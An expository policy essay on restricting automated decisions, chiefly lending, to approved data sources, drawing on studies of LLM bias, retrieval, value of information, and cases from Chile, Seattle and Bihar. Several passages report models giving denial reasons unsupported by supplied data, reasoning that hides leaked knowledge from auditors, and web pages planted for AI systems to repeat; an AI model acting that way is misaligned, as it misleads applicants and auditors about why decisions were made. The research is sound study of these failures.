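A model is unlikely to have learned anything about Dana herself, but it may well have learned something about her employer, her neighbourhood or people with her surname. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of neighbourhood using 8,373 real American mortgage applications. They gave four small open models two versions of each application, with the applicant's income, loan amount and all other personal details unchanged. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's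 share of minority residents and its relative income, which the researchers matched closely.

Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the minority version and 34.0 percent of the other. The fourth model showed almost no gap in denials but gave more reasons for denying the minority version. A model adapted for finance often cited credit history, although the researchers had supplied no credit data. It did so in 52.6 percent of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, against 45.9 percent for the matched white neighbourhoods. A log that ties each reason to a record would have shown that these credit-history reasons had no data behind them.

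The gate would not have caught the gap in denials, because census figures are official, accurate and lawfully collected, but it can remove fields that the decision doesn't need. Telling the model to disregard the neighbourhood was much less reliable. That instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but widened another model's from 4.1 to 4.6. The gaps may be a different size at a real lender, because the models were small, they were given no credit scores, and the prompts weren't in the format each model was trained on.

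Names can have the same effect. *MortarBench* (2026) added deposits from invented people and companies to bank statements and asked models which deposits might be of foreign origin. On average, the models picked out deposits with non-English names 58.3 percentage points more often than those with English names. A purpose-built agent reduced the gap to 33.1 points. However, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that the model Gemma-3-12B approved mortgages at the same rate for applicants with the same credit profile, whether their names were typically white or typically Black. Since models differ this much, a lender has to test the one it uses.

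### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can set its knowledge aside on request. The researchers gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events settled before every model's cutoff and the rest about later events. They told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If that had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well. The instruction closed 48 percent of the performance gap between the two groups.

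The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also looked at events from late 2024, which fell before one model's cutoff and after another's. The model whose training could have included the answers did much better, although the two did about equally well on events after both cutoffs.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the leak. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned a forbidden fact, yet their gap was larger than the other models'. An auditor therefore can't tell from an explanation that cites only approved records whether the decision came from those records.

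Models follow documents well when nothing else in the context contradicts them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each after a sentence that gave a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models had given their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. All five models held on to well-known facts more than obscure ones.

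This suggests that a lender should show a model the records on Dana's employer before asking for its impression of the company. The risk is higher if the employer is famous, because the model may have learned about a bankruptcy that the company has since recovered from.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often models follow a document. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed it nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

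Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a model that ignores its documents, because the model's own answer usually matches the document's. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked for this by changing one key fact in a scientific paper, along with every mention that depended on it, and asking the same question again. They tested a small model before and after distillation, a kind of training in which a larger model corrects a smaller one.

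| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on the altered paper | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Kept the old answer after the change, of those first answered correctly | 20.1% | 35.8% |

The training looks like an improvement if you read only the first row. A vendor could ship such an update in good faith, and the lender's system would become more accurate on average while relying less on the applicant's file. The effect was strongest where the model had favoured the original answer before the training. Further training on pairs of documents that supported different answers undid a little over half of the loss on altered papers and kept most of the gain on the originals.

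### Curated sources against the open web

The closest thing to a direct test of a source list comes from medicine. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity search assistants on 130 neurology questions, asked four times each. In one condition the assistants searched the open web. In the other, a setting in the search tool restricted them to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which condition they came from. The study also included OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only medical literature.

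| System | Correct, open web | Correct, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |
| OpenEvidence | – | 82% |

The restriction helped every assistant, and the weakest one most. For the two stronger assistants, the share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed. Their gain came from turning partly right answers into right ones, which matters less to a patient than avoiding a dangerous mistake. The assistants also did worse on case descriptions than on factual questions, and an insurer's decision about Dana's mother is closer to a case description.

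The design favours the restricted search, because the researchers wrote the questions from the same academy's guidelines. A search limited to the documents that contain the answers should do better than one that has to find those documents first. The researchers suggest repeating the test with American questions and European guidelines, which would be much more informative.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers to 50 questions with and without passages from the German guideline on oral cancer. An automated judge found invented or contradicted content in 42 percent of answers without the guideline and 4 percent with it. Accuracy rose clearly in the three weaker models and only slightly in the two strong ones. Human graders could tell which answers had used the guideline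 98.5 percent of the time, so the researchers relied on the judge and the retrieval logs instead. The study compared using the guideline with using no documents at all, so it shows the value of supplying a good source but not of excluding others.

Restricting the sources also reduces how many questions the system can answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a public service in Iceland before the country's referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of expert-written articles and once from the web. Reviewers judged that 91.5 percent of the web answers addressed the question, against 48.5 percent of those from the archive, which nobody had updated since 2013. But they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in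 35 percent of the web answers they reviewed. When the archive contained an answer, they thought it publishable with minor edits 87 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the web.

The archive system usually reported that it lacked the material, which is the behaviour a certified-source requirement depends on. The web answers that had flagged sources were about as fluent as the others, so a reader couldn't have identified them by fluency.

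The same researchers tested whether listing trusted sites in the model's instructions would restrict its citations to those sites. The list raised those sites' share of citations from 12 percent to 21 percent, so about four in five citations still went to other sites. The Perplexity restriction worked because the search tool enforced it.

Open search is also vulnerable to pages planted for AI systems to find and repeat. A list of approved websites reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because respectable sites publish outsiders' work. In the Icelandic study, every page on Vísir, a mainstream news site, that reviewers called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public. An approver should therefore list only the parts of a site that its own editors control.

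### What an auditor can test

A scoring model with fixed fields combines the same 20 or so pieces of information about every applicant by a fixed formula, while an agent decides what to look up and when to stop.

| Check | Scoring model with fixed fields | Agent that chooses its own searches |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved data | Compare every field's source with the list | Compare the gate's log with the list; training remains unchecked |
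| Repeatability | Recompute a logged case and expect the same score | Rerun the case many times and count the different outcomes |
| Effect of one record | Change the value and recompute | Change the fact in the document, rerun and report how often the decision follows |
| Missing record | Blank each field in turn and confirm that the code stops | Remove the record and count how often the agent decides anyway |
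| Irrelevant details | Confirm that no field holds them | Swap names or neighbourhoods and compare the decisions |

For the scoring model, most of these checks give exact answers. If the auditor removes the $3,000 debt and recomputes, the change in Dana's estimated risk is exactly what the debt added. The model may still have learned a bad pattern from past loans, but the auditor can see which fields it uses and how each one affects the score.

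For the agent, only the gate's log gives an exact answer. The other checks give rates estimated from samples. If the auditor changes a decisive fact in 300 files and the decision changes accordingly every time, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, as in the consent check. She would have to repeat the test after every model update and run it on the system exactly as the lender uses it. In the Icelandic study, the live system never cited the national broadcaster in 287 answers. A few days later, the same model with nearly the same instructions and a different output format cited it 50 times.

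Letting an agent search for longer doesn't clearly improve its answers. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft, including 300 about features added after their sources ended. One fixed round of searching made models more likely to say they didn't know in 38 of 40 set-ups. Allowing up to two more rounds made them less likely to say so in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Some models declared that a new item didn't exist because they had found no mention of it. An agent that did this with naturalisation records would conclude that somebody isn't a citizen because it couldn't find their record.

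A lender that wants to use an agent can therefore give it a fixed plan, with the same look-ups for every applicant, and let only an officer add to it. The auditor should compare the gate's list with a dated copy from the approver, since a list the lender maintains itself proves little. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the related point that a deployer's own controls can limit what an agent reaches but don't settle what authority it acts under.

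Many lenders could make the decision without an agent. A language model would read the documents and fill in the fixed fields, copying the passage that supports each value. Code would check that the passage appears in the document, and the scoring model would decide. An auditor could then have people read a sample of the same documents and count how often their values differ from the language model's. The fields should hold only what a page states, such as an amount, a date or a payer's name. A field for "possible foreign income" would bring back the problem with non-English names, and the scoring model would treat the guess as a fact.

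## Handling useful evidence from outside the approved list

A gate that blocks every unapproved source also blocks some true and useful facts, such as Dana's nine years of on-time rent. There is a mathematical argument that discarding such evidence can never improve a decision. An approver needs to know when that argument holds.

### Good's argument for using all the evidence

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

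Suppose a lender must choose between lending and refusing without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Let *P*(*S*) be the probability of each possible state *S* (she repays, or she defaults), and let *U*(*A*, *S*) be what act *A* is worth to the lender in that state. If the lender decides at once, the most it can expect is

value now = max over *A* of [Σ over *S* of *P*(*S*) *U*(*A*, *S*)].

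If it first looks at some evidence, which may turn out in different ways *e*, and then picks the best act for the result it sees, it can expect

value after looking = Σ over *e* of *P*(*e*) × max over *A* of [Σ over *S* of *P*(*S* | *e*) *U*(*A*, *S*)].

Good proved that the expected value of deciding after looking is never smaller than the expected value of deciding now. The act that is best now will still be available after the lender looks. If the lender took that act whatever it saw, its expected value would be the same as now, because the probabilities after looking average out to the probabilities before. Choosing the best act for each result can only match or beat that. Looking is worth something whenever at least one possible result would change the decision.

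*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same inequality for an AI system that chooses which observations to retrieve before it acts. By this argument, restricting such a system to approved sources can only make its decisions worse or leave them unchanged.

The argument has conditions, though, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several conditions and the people who showed what happens without them. Some are technical, but others matter a good deal to a lender:

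- The evidence has to be free. Checking a rent record takes staff time, and an applicant may lose some privacy.
- The lender has to weigh the evidence correctly. If it believes that a document is rarer among defaulters than it really is, looking at the document can cost it money.
- It has to be free to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that someone who must act on a signal can end up worse off, even if the signal costs nothing. A lender whose policy obliges it to approve anyone with a landlord's letter is in this position.
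- Looking must not change the facts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that other people's responses can make information harmful. Once applicants know that lenders want rent records, some of them will produce rent records.

Good's formula also includes only what the lender values. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, defends the principle but contrasts it with anti-discrimination rules that require a decision-maker to disregard an applicant's sex. A legislature can ban a kind of data for such reasons even if the data predict default well, and privacy alone could justify the EU's ban on social network data in lending.

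### A worked example with rent records

Suppose a lender gains 10 on each repaid loan and loses 50 on each default, and 20 percent of applicants would default. Lending to everyone would lose an average of 2 per applicant (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2), so the lender refuses everyone.

Now suppose 80 percent of the people who would repay can prove they pay their rent on time, and 40 percent of those who would default can too. The table shows the results for 100 applicants.

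| Group | Would repay | Would default | Value of lending, per applicant in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80 | 20 | −2.0 |
| Has proof of rent | 64 | 8 | +2.4 |
| Has no proof | 16 | 12 | −4.4 |
| Shows proof, if every defaulter can fake it | 64 | 20 | −3.6 |

The lender breaks even if one borrower in six defaults. Among the 72 applicants with genuine rent records, only one in nine defaults, so the lender approves them and refuses the rest. If a rule bars rent records, the lender goes back to refusing everyone. It gives up 2.4 in profit per applicant, and 64 people who would have repaid go without a loan.

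If every defaulter can fake the proof, trusting it costs the lender 3.6 per applicant. Refusing everyone costs nothing, so in that case the lender is better off with a rule that bars the proof.

The lender loses 3.6 because it still reads the proof as it did before anyone had a reason to fake it, so this result doesn't refute Good. A lender that understood the situation would see that the 16 applicants without proof were all going to repay. It would lend only to them and earn 1.6 per applicant, until the defaulters caught on and stopped showing proof.

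Faking has to be fairly common before the proof becomes worthless. Twelve of the 20 defaulters have no genuine proof. If a share *f* of those 12 fake it, lending to everyone who shows proof is worth 2.4 − 6*f* per applicant, which is positive if fewer than 40 percent of them fake it. An approver who has found a few forged rent letters therefore needs to estimate how many are forged before she has a reason to ban them.

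### Evidence that people can manipulate

More people fake a document when they gain more from it. Suppose a fake costs a defaulter slightly more than half of what a full loan is worth to him. If the lender gives a full loan to anyone with proof of rent, faking is profitable, and the lender loses 3.6 per applicant. If it gives only half-size loans on the same proof, faking is no longer profitable, so defaulters don't do it, and the lender earns 1.2 per applicant.

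The lender will find it hard to keep offering only half-size loans. Once it sees that nearly everyone with proof is honest, full loans look safe and profitable, but offering them brings back fake proof.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a general version of this problem. In their model each person has a true quality, such as creditworthiness, and a separate ability to game the system. The decision-maker sees

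data = true quality + *m* × *β* × gaming ability,

where *β* is the weight that the decision puts on the data and *m* measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The decision-maker wants a rating as close as possible to each person's true quality, so it tries to minimise the average squared error.

The table gives the error for a simple case in which *m* is 1 and true quality and gaming ability vary equally from person to person but are unrelated. The error from ignoring the data is set at 1.

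| How the decision-maker uses the data | Weight *β* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 1.00 |
| Takes them at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits the weight until it matches how people behave | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this case, banning the data is no worse than accepting them uncritically. If gaming ability varied more than true quality, the ban would be better. But the best weight is always above zero, so under this model it is better to give manipulable evidence less weight than to exclude it. Exclusion makes sense mainly when users would otherwise accept the data uncritically and nobody can prevent it.

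Frankel and Kartik also explain why a lender can't easily commit to the best weight on its own. A bank that deliberately underuses the data loses out to competitors that don't, so a market with many banks settles at the refitted weight. An outside party has to impose the lower weight. An approver could do this by capping how far an unapproved source may move a score, which is less drastic than a ban.

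The model covers only straight-line rules and measures only accuracy. It also treats all manipulation as faking, though someone who improves her rent record by paying on time has done something useful.

### People whom the approved files leave out

Outside evidence matters most to people whose credit file is empty or too thin to score. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million American adults, or 11 percent, had no credit file in December 2010. In June 2025 the CFPB (2025) lowered its estimate to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent, because its earlier data had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

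The correction lowered the share of adults without a score, with or without a file, only from 19.3 to 18.5 percent, because most of the people it reclassified have a file that a standard model cannot score. By December 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7 percent) had no file and another 9.8 percent had a file without a score, for a total of about 32 million people, or one adult in eight. A rule that accepted only bureau files would leave a lender with no basis for assessing them.

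There is decent evidence that other data can make up for what approved sources lack. In 2019 FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, tested bank-account data from six nonbank lenders. Measures of cash flow predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores did, and often helped distinguish risk among borrowers with similar scores. However, the lenders had already accepted these borrowers, so the results are weaker evidence about the people they had turned away.

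Data that is easier to collect can also predict well. A 2020 study by Tobias Berg and colleagues examined more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture seller that let customers pay later. Ten pieces of information that any website can see, such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, predicted non-payment slightly better than the credit bureau's score.

An approver should treat an applicant's email provider very differently from rent payments read directly from a bank account. A new email address costs nothing, so a lender that rewarded certain providers would soon see more of them. Faking twelve monthly rent payments in the bank record would cost a year's rent, though an applicant could fake a screenshot of them in a few minutes. If a study measured predictive power before anyone gamed the data, an approver should expect that power, the face-value weight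 in Frankel and Kartik's model, to fall once gaming begins.

### What happens when lenders lose true records

Barring a source also affects people who have no records in it. If a lender can no longer see who defaulted, everyone who didn't default looks slightly riskier.

In February 2012, a new law in Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for anyone whose overdue debts at the end of 2011 came to less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. The law cleared the past defaults of about 2.8 million people, 21 percent of adults. Bureaus still recorded new defaults. Banks could still see missed payments to other banks through their regulator, but not missed payments to department stores, which lend to more Chileans than the banks do.

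Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used data on every bank borrower in one country to train a model that predicted each person's chance of default, with and without the deleted records. Removing the records made the prediction worse for 61 percent of people. The researchers then compared each group's borrowing after the deletion with that of similar groups in earlier half-years.

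| Group | Change in predicted default | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Looked safer after the deletion | −29% | +11.7% |
| Looked riskier after the deletion | +22% | −6.4% |
| Both groups together | | −3.5% |

Total lending fell by about $40 million over six months because the deletion made more people look riskier than safer. Poorer borrowers lost the most in proportion, and the people who looked riskiest after the deletion resembled the beneficiaries except that they had not defaulted. Typical interest rates on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 26 percent. Within three years, almost as many people had defaults on record as before the deletion.

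The estimates assume that the deletion didn't affect people whose predicted risk stayed the same. A comparison of borrowers just above and below the 2.5 million peso limit supports this assumption. Borrowing less isn't always bad for the borrower, and the study leaves out other gains, such as getting a job because of a clean record.

The American case is closer to a certified-source requirement. The three national credit bureaus agreed to keep court records in credit files only if the records carried enough identifiers and had been updated within the past 90 days. Civil judgments and many tax liens failed this test, and the bureaus removed them in July 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020) found that people who had such a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more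 likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debts both rose by 6 percent. Among people who had never had a court record, credit shifted from groups where such records were common to groups where they were rare.

Seth Zimmerman, one of the economists who studied Chile, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". His claim that this often happens is fair, but the effect depends on what the rule removes. Chile deleted records that were mostly true and relevant, while a source list that removes records attached to the wrong person loses much less useful information. Excluding rent records is closer to the Chilean case, because without them Dana looks like the tenants who didn't pay.

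### The Seattle Flu Study

Health regulators often certify the laboratory that produces data. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, an American laboratory needs a certificate before it can report a patient's result for use in care. Research laboratories are exempt, but those that use the exemption generally can't give people their individual results.

The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs since late 2018. When the first confirmed American case of Covid appeared in the Seattle area in January 2020, Helen Chu, an infectious disease expert on the study, wanted to test the swabs for the new virus. Fink and Baker reported this in a New York Times article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

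The team had developed its own test but couldn't get permission to use it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) referred the team to the FDA, which couldn't approve the test because the laboratory had no clinical certificate. Getting one through the agency that runs Medicare could take months. Officials also objected that the participants hadn't explicitly agreed to this use of their swabs. Doerr and Wagner (2020), in *Research ethics in a pandemic*, point out that participants had agreed to tests for flu and other respiratory germs. The testing wouldn't have needed further consent if a health authority had designated it a public health activity, but none did.

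Meanwhile the approved source failed. The test kits the CDC had sent to state laboratories gave invalid results, and for more than two weeks only five of those laboratories, not including Washington State's, could run the test.

On 25 February the team started testing without permission. Three days later it found the virus in a swab from a teenager who hadn't travelled. The team told local health officials, and the state laboratory, which could finally run tests, confirmed the result the next morning. Federal officials told Chu to stop. A day later they let the team test new swabs collected with a new consent form, but not the thousands it had already stored. On 2 March the university's ethics board decided it would be unethical not to test and report the results. A week later, state regulators enforcing Medicare's rules stopped the work again.

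The rules probably delayed detection by less time than this account suggests. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* reports that when the study eventually tested its stored swabs, none of the 5,270 collected between 1 January and 20 February was positive, and the earliest positive swab dated from 21 February. If officials had given permission on 10 February, when the team's funder asked the CDC for help, the study would have found nothing for at least 11 days and could have raised the alarm about a week sooner than it did. That week mattered, since at least 22 people in the Seattle region had died by 10 March, but earlier permission wouldn't have revealed the virus in January.

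The regulators also had reason to be cautious. The FDA's commissioner warned that false results can do serious harm, and a laboratory that has never handled patients' samples may mix them up. Chu said she understood why the protections existed but objected to how long it took to get past them. The certification rule had no fast route for a good but uncertified source, and no plan for an approved source that stopped working.

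### India's voter roll and the Aadhaar card

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India ordered a "special intensive revision" of the voter roll in Bihar, a state with about 79 million registered voters and an election due that autumn. Every voter had to return a form within about a month. Those who hadn't been on the roll in 2003 also had to send documents.

The Commission listed 11 kinds of document, including passports, birth certificates, school certificates, caste certificates and government land allotment papers. It left out Aadhaar, the identity card that almost every Indian adult has, and the voter identity card that the Commission itself issues.

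The Commission had a reasonable argument for leaving Aadhaar off its list. Residents of any nationality can get the card, and under the law that governs it, it isn't proof of citizenship, which voters must have. But a caste certificate or a land allotment paper doesn't prove citizenship either, and the Commission accepted both. Opposition parties suspected its motives. Even if its motives were good, a list like this would shut out eligible poor people, because they are the least likely to have passports or school certificates and often have Aadhaar.

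The Supreme Court changed the list in steps:

1. On 10 July 2025 it noted that the Commission's list wasn't exhaustive and suggested that the Commission also consider Aadhaar, the voter card and ration cards.
2. On 22 August it ordered the Commission to let people left off the draft roll apply online with either Aadhaar or one of the 11 documents.
3. On 8 September it ordered the Commission to treat Aadhaar as a twelfth document, but only to prove identity. Officials could check that a card was genuine, and it would not count as proof of citizenship.

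The September order approves Aadhaar as proof of identity but not of citizenship, as an approver might approve SAVE for confirming citizenship but not for denying it. But an official who accepts Aadhaar still has to settle citizenship, and the order doesn't give the voter a document for that. The order also came a week after the deadline for claims, although the Commission continued to accept them.

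The final roll, which the Commission published at the end of September, had about 4.7 million fewer names than the June roll. Anand's *Yes SIR, no voters* gives the same figure for the voters "erased". The number includes people who had died, moved away or registered twice, so it doesn't show how many eligible voters the document rules kept out. Finding that out would require visiting a sample of the people whose names were removed.

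In May 2026 the Court upheld the revision and accepted that the Commission could make a limited inquiry into citizenship to decide who belongs on the roll. *With Great Deference Comes Great Power* (Dhonchak 2026) criticises the judgment as too deferential, and *Bihar to Bengal, the great Indian disenfranchisement* (Dasgupta 2026) argues that excluding voters undermines the principle that a government's legitimacy rests on the popular will. The Court has since tried to limit the damage of a wrong removal, saying in August that coming off the roll doesn't by itself take away anyone's other rights, according to *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss* (Jain 2026). *SC issues notice to ECI on SIR, voter deletions* (Mohanty 2026) reports that in October the Court asked the Commission to respond to a new challenge.

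### Provisional approval

An approver can admit an untested source for a limited time and on conditions, then use the results to decide whether to approve it permanently. For example, on 29 February 2020 the FDA let clinical laboratories use their own Covid tests before it had reviewed them, provided that they had checked the tests themselves and reported positive results to health authorities immediately. It also recommended a note on every result saying that FDA review was pending. Ten laboratories were testing patients under the policy by 10 March. *Rapid deployment of SARS-CoV-2 testing* describes a California laboratory that started work on 12 March and returned its first clinical result eight days later. By October it had returned more than 150,000.

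Provisional approval can also let in bad sources. In March 2020 the FDA allowed companies to sell Covid antibody tests without its review. Many performed poorly, and in May the agency began requiring applications. Two of its officials later wrote that the original policy had been flawed. An approver therefore has to limit how much harm a provisional source can do while it is still being evaluated.

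In the rent example, the lender could approve a fixed number of people based on rent records and wait to see how many default. About 250 loans would usually be enough to tell whether the default rate is 11 percent, the rate expected with honest records, or above the break-even rate of 17 percent. If every defaulter was faking, the lender would lose about 4.3 per loan, or 1,070 in all. If the records were honest, it would earn about 830 during the trial and could then continue.

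A trial of rent records is a poor test for fraud, because hardly anyone bothers to fake the records while only a few hundred applicants benefit from them. Faking starts after the approver announces that the records will be accepted everywhere, so she should repeat the test a year or so later.

### Corroboration

Under a corroboration rule, outside evidence counts only after an independent source has confirmed it. The Seattle result became usable when the state laboratory tested the same swab and got the same result. To verify rent payments, a lender could match the payments in a bank account to the address on the lease and check in the property register that the recipient owns the building. A letter from the landlord is weaker evidence because a friend could write it.

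Checking evidence is worthwhile if it's cheap. Suppose again that every defaulter can fake proof of rent, so that 84 of 100 applicants show it. If checking those 84 caught every fake, it would restore the gain of 2.4 per applicant, so it would be worthwhile if each check cost less than about 2.9. If the checks missed one fake in ten, the gain before costs would be 1.8 per applicant, and each check would have to cost less than about 2.1.

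Corroboration fails when the approved source isn't working, as in Seattle before the state laboratory could run the test, or when only one record of the fact exists. A tenant who paid cash to a landlord who has since died may have only a box of receipts. Requiring confirmation in every case would therefore exclude some of the people already missing from the approved files.

### Admitting evidence only in the person's favour

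The third remedy extends the one-sided rule for unlawfully collected data to evidence from unapproved sources. The evidence can help the person, but neither it nor its absence can count against her.

The American mortgage company Fannie Mae already does something like this. Since September 2021, its underwriting software has looked for regular rent payments in applicants' bank statements, with their permission. A steady record can help an application, and missed payments or a lack of records can't hurt it. When Fannie Mae announced the change, it described a sample of applicants who hadn't recently owned a home and whom the software had turned down. It said 17 percent of them would have qualified if the software had counted their rent.

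The cost of the one-sided rule depends on what the lender would do without the evidence. In the original rent example, it would refuse everyone, so the rule costs nothing, because rent records can only turn refusals into approvals. Now suppose only 10 percent of applicants would default. Without rent records, the lender would approve everyone and earn 4 per applicant. With them, it would prefer to refuse the 24 in every 100 applicants who have no records, because a quarter of those would default, and it would earn 5.2 per applicant. The one-sided rule prevents this, which costs the lender 1.2 per applicant. The rule protects 18 people who would repay from being refused, but it also gives loans to 6 who would default. Some lenders would pass on the cost through higher interest rates, as lenders in Chile seem to have done.

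Evidence that can only help a person is also the kind people have most reason to fake, so it works best with at least some corroboration. "In her favour" also needs a clear definition. A loan that Dana can't repay isn't in her favour, and the idea doesn't fit a positive Covid test at all, since the result also matters to other people.

| | Provisional approval | Corroboration | Only in the person's favour |
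|---|---|---|---|
| What it admits | A whole source, for a trial period | A particular fact, once someone confirms it | A particular record, at the person's request |
| Suits | New kinds of data that many people have, such as rent payments | Rare or urgent facts, such as a first case of a disease | Cases where a wrong refusal does most of the harm, such as voting |
| Main weakness | Faking may start after the trial ends | Useless if no second source exists or works | Attracts fakes and costs the deployer money |
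| Who does the work | The approver | The deployer | The person |

Deployers can combine these. The last two would work well together for Bihar's voters. An election office could accept any document in a voter's favour, check doubtful ones against its own records, and keep the voter on the roll until that is done.

The lender could ask Dana whether she wants her rent payments counted, match them to her lease, and let them lower her estimated risk up to a set limit. This would be harder under China's licensing rule, which bars lenders from buying credit data from an unlicensed rent-reporting firm, although Dana could still supply her own records.

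The lender's gate should log each piece of outside evidence with its type, how the lender checked it, and whether it changed the decision. If the same kind of document changes thousands of decisions a year, the approver has a reason to test it for the list and can start with the logged data.

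## Giving people notice, correction and appeal

Supporters of certified sources say these sources make decisions more accountable because it is known who is responsible for every error. For Dana, that is true only if the lender tells her which record it relied on, she can get the record corrected where it originated, and the correction reaches everyone who holds a copy. American credit law has had rules on each of these for decades.

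### Dana's dispute

The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act set most of the timetable. If the lender refuses Dana because of her bureau file, the process runs like this:

1. Within 30 days of receiving her complete application, the lender must tell her it has refused. It must give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.
2. The lender must also name the bureau, disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute it.
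3. Dana tells the bureau that she has repaid the $3,000. The bureau has five business days to pass this on to the creditor and 30 days to finish its investigation, or 45 if she sends more information along the way.
4. The bureau must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. It then has five business days to send her the result.
5. If the creditor finds that it reported a mistake, it must also tell the other national bureaus to which it sent the entry.

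If everyone uses the full time allowed, Dana waits about 67 days, even if she files her dispute the day she hears of the refusal. The Act doesn't require the lender to reopen her case afterwards, so she has to apply again.

The lender must name the credit bureau that supplied the report, but not the entry that led to the refusal. If the reason given is "debts too high for income", Dana has to find out for herself that one repaid debt made the difference. She learns even less if the refusal rests on information from a company that isn't a credit bureau. The lender then has to describe the nature of the information if she asks in writing within 60 days, but it doesn't have to name the supplier.

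Corrections also may not reach everyone who received the original file. The bureau has to notify earlier recipients only if Dana asks, and only those who received her file in the past six months, or two years for employers. Under the EU's GDPR, whoever corrects a person's data must tell every recipient without being asked, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. They must also tell the person who the recipients are if she asks.

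### How well disputes work

In the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of credit reports, about four-fifths of the participants who disputed an entry got a credit bureau to change their report, but they had a trained helper, which most people don't.

The CFPB reported the same year that the bureaus ordinarily settled about 15 percent of disputes themselves and sent the rest to the company that had supplied the entry, usually as a short code without the consumer's documents. The bureaus can now forward documents, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. In a January 2025 order, the CFPB found that Equifax, which was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, had failed to consider documents that consumers sent in. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty.

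The CFPB also counts how often complaints lead to a correction or other relief. The three national bureaus reported relief for nearly 25 percent of the complaints they had to review in 2019 and for less than 2 percent in 2021. Part of the fall may come from how the bureaus classified their responses, and they argue that credit repair firms file many baseless complaints in bulk. Still, the files are unlikely to have become more than ten times as accurate in two years.

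A deeper weakness is that the creditor that made the mistake usually judges the dispute. If it never recorded Dana's repayment, it will check its own ledger and confirm the debt. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that a credit bureau may have to look beyond the original creditor once it has reason to doubt the creditor's word. Dana's receipt should give the bureau such a reason, but only if someone there reads it.

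The American rule that the bureau has to delete an entry if the creditor doesn't answer in time deserves copying. The creditor's silence then hurts the company that wants to use a damaging fact against Dana.

### The Dutch base registers

The Dutch government has something close to a certified-source requirement for the whole state. Ten base registers hold official data on subjects such as residents, businesses, buildings, vehicles and incomes, and a public body that needs one of these facts must generally take it from the register. In the population register, each municipality keeps the entries for its own residents. Agencies that subscribe receive changes automatically, so a resident who moves reports her new address only once.

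An agency that has good reason to doubt an entry in the population register must also tell the municipality, which investigates and can attach a warning to the entry in the meantime. An agency may choose not to rely on the entry while the warning is in place, or once it has reported its own doubt. The credit system has nothing like this. If Dana shows the lender her receipt, the lender has no duty to tell the bureau.

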